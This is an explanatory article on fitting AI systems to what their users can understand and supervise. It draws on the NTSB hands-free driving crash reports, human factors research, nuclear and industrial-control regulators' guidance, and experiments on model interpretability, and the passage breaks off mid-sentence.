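# Limiting AI model complexity and scope of use to what human users can understand and operate

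## What it means to fit an AI system to its users

Fitting an AI system to its users means matching it to their competence, meaning their ability, under working conditions, to predict the system, notice and correct its errors, and manage without it. Engineers and psychologists encountered the problem of matching machines to their operators decades ago in chemical plants and cockpits. It arises wherever a person has to supervise a machine that usually performs well, as when a doctor uses a risk score or a programmer uses a coding agent. Possible responses include limiting the system, training its users, and giving them better displays and controls.

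A fatal road accident illustrates a mismatch between an AI system and its user. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit the back of a stationary Honda in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describe the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

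Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned in general terms that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off. A separate emergency braking system was switched on, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect such a system to react to a stationary car at that speed in the dark.

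The driver had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and the NTSB judged that he understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do. The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, but he was looking at the navigation screen. The NTSB gives two figures for how long he looked at the road in the last five seconds, at most 0.4 seconds and about 1 second, both too short. The car had warned him twice in the preceding half-minute, but a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset its distraction timer. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction and over-reliance, meaning that he let the car keep driving when he should have taken over. It named the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor.

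If users cannot understand a system or operate it correctly, should someone limit it, and how? The NTSB came close to answering this when discussing a related feature that lets drivers set a cruising speed 20 mph above the posted limit. It wrote that expecting drivers to weigh the risk of speeding against the weaknesses of the sensors "is not an effective safety strategy".

### Three kinds of limit

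A designer, employer or regulator can limit the model, its uses or its users.

Model complexity is the amount a person would have to hold in mind to work out the model's output. One can count it in inputs, rules or levels of a decision tree, and a complexity limit is a maximum set in advance for the users' sake. Rudin (2018) compares two criminal justice models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 factors. A model of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests about as well.

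Scope of use covers the tasks and conditions for which people may use a system, and how much it may do on its own. Ford's software allows hands-free driving only on mapped highways with separate entrance and exit ramps, and only up to 80 mph. Engineers call such a set of conditions the operational design domain. The limit doesn't change the model and works without the driver's cooperation, which is why the NTSB approved of it. But a limit can be too loose. When the driver's hands are on the wheel, the same car will steer and hold its speed up to 113 mph, well above the speeds its emergency braking can handle.

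The third option is to restrict who may use the system. Drivers get access to hands-free BlueCruise by subscribing, without a test of skill. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E using BlueCruise killed two people in Philadelphia. The NTSB estimated that its driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard for impairment. It repeated an earlier call for new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. That would exclude people only while they are drunk, whereas a licence or training requirement excludes them until they qualify.

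The main alternative to all of these is to raise user competence. A company can also lower it. Fortune (2026) described a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed. After the two crashes, the NTSB recommended a mix of approaches. It asked for tighter speed settings and for driver monitoring that adds up short distractions, but did not ask Ford for a simpler model. Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously.

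### Understanding, error boundaries and time

User competence involves three abilities, and a person may have one without the others. The first is understanding how a model works, meaning being able to follow it from input to output. The second is knowing its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. The third is being able to act before an error does harm.

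A loan officer could recompute a credit score by hand without knowing that it is unreliable for the self-employed. A nurse could learn over the years that a monitor gives false alarms whenever the patient turns over, without knowing anything about the software. The San Antonio driver knew in general that he had to watch the road, but he could not have learned about the 65 mph cut-off from his manual. Because he was looking at the screen, he had no time to use what he did know.

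Half a second can decide whether a driver crashes. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead, just after drivers had looked back at the road. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond, and they crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. These people were driving by hand, and drivers who have settled into supervising an automated system would probably do worse.

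Simplifying a model makes it easier to follow how it reaches an output, and often easier to see where it fails. This does little for a user who has two seconds to react. If failures develop that fast, a model with three rules is hardly safer to supervise than one with three million parameters, and the remedy has to be a narrower scope of use or a second automatic system.

### Kinds of model

How much a user can follow depends first on the type of model. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a reader can see what every input contributes. A decision tree is a series of questions (is the patient over 65? is the blood pressure low?) in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. Both are interpretable if they are small enough for a person to follow from input to output. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a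 guide for the British public sector, Leslie (2019) points out that a linear model with ten thousand inputs is too large for a person to follow, even though every step in it is trivial. Leslie treats interpretability as a matter of degree that depends on the reader, since an explanation that satisfies an auditor may mean nothing to a caseworker.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations. These calculations use weights, often millions of them, that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. A language model is a large neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text, and through this has become able to answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks. These are black-box models because users cannot follow how they turn inputs into outputs. Rudin also uses the term for models that a company keeps secret, even if they are simple.

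Explanations added after the fact are meant to make up for this by using a second, simpler procedure to describe what the black box seems to be doing. LIME, a well-known method, slightly alters the input, records how the output changes, and fits a small linear model to those changes. Other methods highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the result, but these highlights can convey little. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog in which almost the same areas are highlighted as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute".

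Developers often report a model's accuracy as its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case with the condition in question higher than a randomly chosen case without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC describes only the model, but a hospital or court gets team performance, which is the quality of the final decisions the user and AI make together, with a deduction for the user's effort.

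### The origins in human factors research

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, described most of this before neural networks were in common use. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. It argues that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, yet leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate and the duty to step in when the automation fails.

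Taking over from an automated system takes more skill than routine work, but automation removes the practice that maintains that skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the process also fades without use, and operators lose track of what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a sense of the plant's current state, which someone just called in by an alarm does not have.

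Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". The plant uses a computer because it decides faster than the operator, on more factors and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which relies on the same judgement the computer was there to replace.

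Bainbridge's solution amounts to a limit on complexity. If a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and criteria that the person can understand, and work at a pace the person can follow, even where another method would be technically more efficient. She also wanted operators to take manual control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, to practise on a simulator. She suspected that the most successful automated systems need the most operator training because they give operators the least practice. She thought neither manual control nor simulator practice would be enough for failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors. The response to such failures must be automatic, she argued, and if nobody can make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Baxter, Rooksby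 and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, returned to the ironies she had listed three decades earlier, by which time society depended on far more complex systems.

Bainbridge also mentions an experiment in which performance got worse with a computer's help. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer was extra work. People can rely on a machine too little as well as too much. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". Misuse leads people to monitor the machine badly or bias their decisions towards it. False alarms are the usual cause of disuse. If a fault occurs once in a thousand cases, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 percent of healthy cases, staff will hear about ten false alarms for each true one and will soon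 start ignoring the alarm.

Ford faced this trade-off with stationary vehicles. A cruise control that braked for every suspicious shape might have led owners to switch it off, but one that ignored stopped cars at high speed left it to an alert driver to avoid them. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. On this view, designers are partly responsible for over-reliance, and limiting the system is a more natural remedy than adding another warning to the manual.

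### Two starting positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do when a system is too complex for its users to understand or operate. Rudin argues that people making serious decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so every such explanation is wrong in some cases. If an explanation matches the model in nine cases out of ten, the user can't tell which cases it gets wrong.

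Rudin's other arguments concern daily work. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to account for it themselves, but many may not know it is missing. They would see the gap at once in a model with three rules. Long forms also lead to more mistakes. If each entry has an independent 1 percent chance of being mistyped, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error, compared with about 2 percent for a form with two entries. Rudin accepted that some serious decision might need a black box, but she had not yet come across one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) limits the rule to decisions where even one false positive or false negative could be too many, and excludes uses such as handwriting recognition and online advertising.

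The opposing view is that withholding a more accurate system because its users cannot understand it would harm the people the limit is meant to protect, such as a patient who would have survived with a better diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that medicine has always relied on treatments whose workings nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful tests of whether something works can deserve more trust than a plausible explanation of why it should. Some tasks may also have no good interpretable model, since Leslie expects the most effective methods for images, speech and video to be opaque.

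The disagreement is partly about how much accuracy a simple model loses, which varies with the task. It also depends on whether users who can follow a model will catch its errors in practice, as Rudin's side assumes, and whether accuracy in a trial will carry over to a ward with different patients and staff, as London's side assumes. Six years after London's paper, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) were still sorting through the arguments as they apply to medicine in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*.

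Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, think engineers can often avoid the choice. They argue that constraining the AI itself reduces its capability, so it is better to leave it unconstrained and put a simple, well-tested safety layer around it, as nuclear plants do with their reactor shutdown systems. In their example of a car, AI handles the cruise control while radar or laser sensors and a few fixed rules prevent collisions. This works only where the safety layer covers the conditions in which people use the AI. On Interstate 10, the emergency braking could not be relied on to recognise a stationary car at 75 mph in the dark, and the man who was the last safeguard was reading a map. Winther and Fredriksen's paper does not cover the interaction between people and AI.

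## Deciding whether a task needs AI, and how simple it can be

Before choosing between an interpretable model and a black box, an organisation has to decide whether the task needs AI at all. A pressure switch, a spreadsheet or a fixed maintenance schedule may be enough, and staff probably already know how these fail. Safety engineers have a rule for such choices, which is to pick, from the options that work well enough, the one whose failures people can analyse most fully. It could be called the rule of the simplest adequate technology. Nuclear regulators and cybersecurity agencies have both applied it to AI.

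### The nuclear regulators' paper

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC) start from existing engineering standards, under which technology should be "as simple as possible" so that engineers can analyse how it fails and leave few failure types unknown. They warn that AI could needlessly complicate a system that was straightforward before.

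One reason the regulators gave is that no method existed to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, which makes it hard to rely on one for a safety function. Testing doesn't solve this, because the number of internal states grows so fast with complexity that tests can cover only a tiny share of them.

The regulators' other reason concerns the users, who have little to compare a black-box model's output with. Reactor operators can memorise their plant's logic circuits and readily notice when one is not working as expected. They trust their gauges because gauges are predictable, and they can check a suspicious reading against another instrument. The regulators warn that users may rely on a black-box model too much or too little.

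CNSC, ONR and NRC sort possible uses of AI into four regions by how much a failure would matter and how much the AI does on its own.

| | People decide, with help from the AI | The AI decides, with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: people can check the output before acting on it, and need a robust way of doing so. Example: help with designing or maintaining safety systems. | Region 4: there may be no time to check. The AI has to work properly, or a more robust system has to contain its failures. Example: AI-optimised control and protection. |
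| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: the operator of the plant has the most freedom. | Region 2: people have less time to step in, and someone has to keep the model up to date. |

A use of AI that looks harmless can still affect safety, even if the AI has no safety function. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyzes maintenance data from a reactor's turbines and recommends dropping some of the maintenance. The turbines then shut down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can force the reactor to shut down too, which puts extra demands on its safety systems.

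The line between regions 3 and 4 depends on whether a person has time to check. Time is not always enough, as the safety consultancy Adelard points out in its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which ONR commissioned. The *Route Map* separates failures that a person or a conventional monitor would notice from plausible but wrong outputs, which may go unnoticed until they harm other parts of the plant. An engineer could therefore spend a week reviewing an AI-generated design and still miss a plausible error. The *Route Map* rates a system with a minor effect on safety as low risk if its failures are detectable and medium risk if they are not. For a safety-critical system, the ratings are medium and high.

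The 2024 paper represents neither requirements nor guidance, according to its disclaimer, and later publications have not changed that. NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and reported in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some points needed clarifying. It is now working with French and German organisations on a framework for using language processing in nuclear oversight, such as classifying event reports. In Britain, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes seven months of workshops in which regulators and companies examined proposed uses of AI. It reuses the four regions but is not a formal regulatory position either. One of the project's aims was to move gradually from uses with low autonomy and low safety significance towards more ambitious ones, so ONR evidently does not treat simplicity as a reason to exclude AI.

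### The guidance for industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the gates of a dam or the pumps of a waterworks. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). This voluntary guidance advises companies to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before pursuing a more complex one with AI, and to weigh security, performance, complexity, cost and safety.

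Companies should also judge whether they can maintain the system after buying it, including whether they can afford the staff to do so. An AI model can become less accurate when a production process changes, and someone has to notice this and update it. If the staff can't follow how the model reaches its outputs, they will take longer to find a fault and recover from it.

The agencies are blunter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants because they can produce plausible but false answers. The guidance places language models mostly in a company's business network, where they might work on data exported from the plant, and smaller predictive models closer to the machinery.

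CISA and its partners illustrate the decision with a fictional company that wants AI to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company will consider the project a success if it cuts downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent, and improves overall equipment effectiveness by 10 percent. The system may not push network use above 80 percent of bandwidth. Its alarms must include context, give staff something they can act on, and rarely be false.

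The example is less thorough than the advice around it. It does not compare the AI with a simpler option, such as servicing the generator after a fixed number of hours or sounding an alarm when vibration passes a set level. The only risk it mentions is that the company might replace equipment too early. It leaves out the risk that the AI misses a failure, although the nuclear regulators' turbine example shows what skipped maintenance can cause. The cost target is also easy to meet for the wrong reason, since a company that stops inspecting its generators will save money until one breaks.

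Its largest gap concerns the users. Bandwidth has a numerical limit, but "rare" false alarms do not. The assessment lists maintenance personnel as stakeholders without asking any of these questions:

- Can they tell a wrong warning from a right one, and with what instruments?
- How many false warnings will they put up with before they ignore a true one?
- Will they still look at a generator that the AI considers healthy?
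- Who decides when an experienced mechanic disagrees with the AI?
- Can they plan the work if the system is down?

Other parts of the guidance answer some of these questions. They recommend training staff to check AI outputs against temperature, vibration and voltage readings or their own senses, comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, and setting thresholds for going back to a system without AI. But the fictional company could meet all its targets without doing any of this.

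### An order for the questions

Neither document arranges its advice as a series of steps, but together they support one. It helps to begin with the questions that could make the rest unnecessary. One of these, from Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), also written for ONR, is whether an engineer could specify a simple procedure for computing the right decision. If so, conventional software or hardware would probably be the better choice.

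| Question | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What has to improve, and by how much? | Records of errors, delays, costs and harm under the present method | The target defines "adequate" for every option |
| 2. Can an engineer write down a rule that gives the right output? | The rule, and its results on past cases | If so, use conventional software |
| 3. Does an established method reach the target? | Its results on the same cases as the AI's | If so, keep to that method |
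| 4. What harm could a wrong output do, directly or indirectly? | A hazard analysis that follows wrong outputs through the whole plant | The less harm, the lighter the checks can be |
| 5. Can the actual users spot a wrong output in time? | Timed trials in which some outputs are wrong | If so, the AI can advise them |
| 6. If they can't, can a simple component keep every output safe? | Tests of the component, and an argument that everything it lets through is safe | If not, narrow the task or do without AI |
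| 7. Can the organisation maintain the system, and work without it? | Named staff, a budget, and a drill with the AI switched off | If not, wait |
| 8. Does the AI prevent more harm than it adds, compared with the best alternative? | Estimates for each option, including the harm done while recovering from failures | If not, choose the alternative |

One proposal that ONR examined shows how much the decision to use AI depends on the target. The nuclear industry has to separate intermediate-level radioactive waste from low-level waste. At the site in question, people pick out the relevant items by eye and check them with gamma-ray detectors, without misclassifying any waste. The proposed AI system would take over the visual step, but it detects only about 80 percent of the items it should. If accuracy were the only criterion, the established method would be the better choice and the inquiry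 would end at question 3.

But the companies want to sort waste faster. The work is repetitive, and some tasks of this kind expose people to radiation. Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that automatic sorting could save more than £400 million across its sites. The manual process may therefore be inadequate even though it makes no errors. In the proposed design, a gamma detector that doesn't use AI checks the items the AI picks out. This will catch items picked out by mistake, but it will catch items the AI overlooked only if the remaining waste also passes a detector, which is unclear from ONR's description.

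### When refusing AI does harm

The main objection to the rule is that doing without AI also harms people. London made this point about patients who miss out on a better diagnosis, and the nuclear regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC accept a version of it. Their example is a glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling hazardous material, which exposes workers to radiation as they use it. An AI-controlled machine doing the work instead might damage the containment, but the regulators think this risk could be negligible compared with the dose the workers would avoid. They advise designers to plan for recovery when the machine fails.

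Adelard argues that if a failure, or the work needed to recover from it, is far more dangerous than the original task, the reliability required of the AI would be too high for anyone to justify using it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a worker receives a dose of 0.1 millisieverts doing a task manually. A machine does the task without exposing anyone unless it jams, in which case a worker receives 5 millisieverts freeing it. The machine reduces the average dose only if it jams in fewer than one run in 50 (0.1 ÷ 5). If it jams once in 200 runs, the average dose falls by three quarters, but if it jams once in 20, the average is two and a half times the manual dose.

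A company could test this before exposing anyone, by running the machine on harmless material. About 150 runs in a row without a jam would show with 95 percent confidence that the jam rate is below one in 50, if the trial resembles the real work. A system protecting a reactor might need a failure rate below one in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 runs in a row without a failure, and a small change in conditions could invalidate them all. The lack of a general method for quantifying AI failures is therefore a smaller obstacle for the glove box than for reactor protection.

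The objection is weaker when a simpler device would spare people the same harm. A remote-controlled arm might keep workers away from the glove box without any AI, so the AI should be compared with the arm. Where no simpler device will do, the rule itself favours AI, since an option that leaves workers exposed to avoidable radiation is hardly adequate. UK law supports the same conclusion, because it requires nuclear operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and a company that turns down a safer method must also justify that choice.

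### A simple component around a complex one

Many tasks fall between these cases because AI would do them better, but nobody can say how often it will fail. For these tasks the regulators, like Winther and Fredriksen, suggest a safety layer built from the simplest possible technology. In the glove box, this could be a mechanical stop that keeps the machine's arm away from the walls. Engineers then don't have to predict every movement the AI might choose, because the stop prevents the dangerous ones. The stop has few parts, and engineers can test it by established methods.

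This also reduces what users have to understand. Suppose an AI system adjusts the temperature of a process to save energy, and a conventional controller keeps the temperature between two fixed values. The operators can't work out why the AI chose a particular setting, but they can learn the two values, check whether the temperature stays between them, and know what to do if it doesn't. The AI is still complex, but the operators don't have to supervise it minute by minute.

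Adelard notes that a controller that keeps an AI's outputs within safe limits does not by itself justify using the AI, because a random number generator behind the same controller would be just as safe. The company still has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional component, and that every combination of permitted settings is safe, which is feasible only if there are few combinations.

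A fixed limit also does little to prevent harm from an answer that looks acceptable. In another proposal that ONR studied, AI inspects X-ray images of welds and clears those without serious defects, and a radiographer looks at only a sample of the cleared images. The target is to match the current industry standard of detecting 90 percent of the defects that need action. "Cleared" is a permitted output, and a simple component can't detect when it is wrong. If it could, the company would use it to inspect the welds instead of the AI.

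For such tasks, the second component has to examine the same evidence in a different way. Adelard's *Route Map* describes a decision tree or set of rules that can veto a neural network's decisions. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports on an exercise in which regulators, plant operators and technologists considered a similar arrangement for real-time monitoring of nuclear plants. For high-stakes decisions, they suggested confirming the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only to supplement conventional analysis. They concluded that being able to explain the AI's output was not enough by itself for uses with higher safety consequences.

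## Testing what users can understand and correct

An organisation can find out by experiment whether its staff will spot a wrong output in time. Because user competence consists of several abilities, there are several tests, listed here roughly from the easiest to set up to the hardest:

1. In a simulation test, users look at a case and predict what the model will output.
2. In a verification test, they look at a case and a suggested output, and judge whether the output follows from the model's rules.
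3. In a changed-input test, they work out whether a change to one input would change the output.
4. In a planted-error test, they work through cases in which some outputs are wrong, and the tester counts how many they correct.
5. In a timed test, they have to make the correction before a deadline taken from the real task.

The same tests can show how much complexity a group of users can handle. The tester builds several versions of a model, for example with 5, 10 and 20 rules, and gives each to a different group, because people who had learned the 5-rule version would have a head start on the next one. Each group first gets the training it would get at work. The complexity limit is the size of the largest version whose users still pass. The participants should be the people who will do the job. Most of the experiments below used members of the public recruited online, so they are better evidence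 of which kinds of complexity cause trouble than of how much a nurse or plant operator can handle.

### Predicting the output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The other used eight inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its output. All participants saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each, and the two versions gave almost identical prices.

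The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a comparison group that worked without a model. After practising on ten apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two weights of the small model predicted its output best. Those shown all eight weights of the larger model did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. Showing users how a model works can make its output harder to predict if there is too much to take in.

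A good score on a simulation test does not prove that someone knows the model's rule. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 graduates to predict how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. The AI classified each curve by whether one stretch of it contained a peak or a valley. A coloured overlay marked that stretch, but for three of the four groups the researchers had shifted it partly out of place. After 20 practice curves with feedback and 20 test curves without, only 37 of the 200 could state the rule.

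The misplaced overlays explain part of this result, but even with a correct overlay only 14 of 51 people stated the rule. In the same group, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, which random guessing would achieve less than 1 percent of the time. Eleven of them described a wrong rule or none. They may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them. That could be enough for an operator who only has to anticipate the system, but not for an official who has to justify a decision to the person it affects.

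The average score of 69 percent is also misleading, because many participants scored much higher and many others scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A tester should therefore report both the average score and the number of users who pass.

The format of an explanation matters too. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the output of a small neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six measurements. One group got a decision tree that approximated the network, another got a set of weights, and a third got a mixture of both. Participants could look at the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

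People correctly predicted 78.7 percent of the mushroom outputs with the tree in view, but only 63.9 percent from memory. For wine, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 percent. People with weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. When people could see the explanation, accuracy on mushrooms was 13 percentage points higher with the tree than with the weights. When they worked from memory, accuracy on wine was 8 points higher with the weights, so neither format was better overall. A test should therefore use the real data and show users only what they will have on their screens at work.

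Bin Rawshan and colleagues also compared two-level trees with three-level trees, and sets of three weights with sets of six, and found no significant difference. Within such a narrow range, the choice of format may matter more than a stricter complexity limit.

The same researchers built CoXAM, a computer model of the users. They assumed that people choose the way of reasoning with the highest value V = U − γT, where U is the chance of being right, T is the expected time, and γ is how much the person minds spending time. In the prediction task, CoXAM's accuracy was typically within about 2 percentage points of the human average. A designer might use such a model to discard poor explanations before recruiting participants. CoXAM can't yet replace a trial with users, because the researchers first adjusted it to fit the people it was imitating.

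### Verifying an output and changing an input

Some kinds of complexity slow people down much more than others. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who met their criteria, chiefly passing the practice questions. Participants predicted recommendations, verified them, and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong.

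The researchers varied the length of the rule sets, the number of times a term recurred, and the number of new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that readers had to learn before they could use the rules. New concepts could add about 20 seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer, extra length about 10 seconds, and repeated terms a few seconds at most. Each new concept added about 6 seconds and each extra line about 1 second. By these figures, people would use ten lines without new concepts faster than five lines with three of them, so a complexity limit that counts only lines could favour a model that takes people longer to use.

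People took roughly 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named and defined separately than when it was spelled out inside the rules. This surprised the researchers, because breaking complicated reasoning into named parts is supposed to make it easier.

Complexity had no clear effect on accuracy in these experiments. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think people stayed accurate by taking longer over the harder rule sets. At work, where time is short, people could make more mistakes with those rule sets.

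Layout also affects reading time. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, showed people 18 rules for predicting the risk of a made-up disease. Participants needed over 40 seconds on average to find the prediction for a patient when the rules were written as ordinary text. Arranging the same rules in columns, one for each input, saved about 19 seconds, and accuracy stayed close to 100 percent. A designer should therefore choose the layout before setting a limit on the number of rules.

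Verification alone does not make a system safe, because it shows whether an output follows from the rules but not whether the rules are right for the case. A clerk could correctly confirm that a benefits system had applied its income rule and still approve a wrong decision because the rule ignored a recent job loss.

Questions about changed inputs are usually harder than prediction questions. In the study by Lage and colleagues, people got more of them wrong and usually took longer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to change the neural network's answer by changing one measurement. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6 percent of trials with weights and 26.8 percent with a tree. A loan officer who has to tell applicants how they could qualify needs this ability, and a good score on a simulation test does not guarantee it.

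### Catching planted errors

The last two apartments in the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues served almost as a planted-error test. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The model overpriced both because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers had found this weakness by reading the model's weights, so an interpretable model can help testers design such a test even if it doesn't help users notice the error.

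On the ten ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one. On average, they would have done even better by copying the model's output, because their changes tended to make the estimates worse. The researchers had expected people to follow the small model with visible weights more closely than the large one with hidden weights, but found no significant difference.

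People with a model estimated the price of the two-bathroom apartment less accurately than people without one. Their estimates were better than the model's, but its high estimate seems to have pulled theirs upwards. People who could see the model's weights made larger errors on this apartment than those who couldn't, and on the three-bathroom apartment they stayed closer to the model's inflated estimate.

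The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case people had been confused by New York prices. The results were much the same.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's price, using a measure called the weight of advice:

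weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model predict $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, people did not follow the small visible model significantly more than the large hidden one. But this time, showing people the model's weights did not make its errors harder to correct. Making their own estimate first may have led people to look carefully at the apartment before the model distracted them.

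The fourth experiment tested whether distraction was the cause. It used only the two-input model, and half of the 800 participants saw a red message next to the unusual apartments that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices. With the message, people in general moved further from the model's prices, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. The researchers concluded that the weights had probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked what was strange about the apartment.

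Such a warning is easy to add if a second program can recognise unusual cases. In the experiment, the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. The warning doesn't help with errors in cases that look ordinary, such as a plausible but wrong reading of an X-ray. Experts might also need it less, since an estate agent would probably notice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms unprompted. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest having users make their own judgement first, or hiding the model's workings until users ask for them.

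A workplace test needs some further precautions:

- The planted errors should resemble mistakes the model really makes, including some in ordinary-looking cases.
- Most of the outputs should be correct, and the tester should count how many of these users reject. Someone who rejects everything catches every error.
- Errors should be about as rare as they are at work, as far as time allows. People who know that every fifth output is wrong will be unusually alert.
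- Users should have to supply the right answer, because noticing an error is of little use to someone who can't correct it.

### Acting in time

The experiments described so far had no deadline. A timed test measures the time from when the error first becomes visible until the user has put the situation right. A correct response counts as a failure if it comes after the harm would have occurred.

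Testers should report the share of errors that users correct in time, not just the average response time. For example, a pump might overheat 40 seconds after a controller makes a mistake, and operators might take 30 seconds on average to correct it. If one in five corrections takes longer than 40 seconds, the pump will still overheat in a fifth of such incidents.

The users should also be doing their normal work when the error occurs. Someone waiting for the error with a hand on the switch will react faster than someone who is filling in a form or has watched a steady display for an hour. A test that began with the San Antonio driver's eyes on the road would have overestimated his ability to prevent the crash.

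A timed test can also show whether a simpler model or better layout is worth trying. Either may help if users fail because reading takes too long, but not if they fail even when the display shows only an instruction to take over.

### When explanations help and when they harm

Teaching people a model's rules can leave them worse at a task than if they had practised without help. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) measure an explanation's effect as the accuracy of people who studied it minus that of people who learned without it. They propose that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window", where the rules are few enough for people to learn and take less mental effort to apply than working out the answer directly. They expect performance to fall if there are too many rules to learn, and expect no benefit if the rules take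 too much effort to apply.

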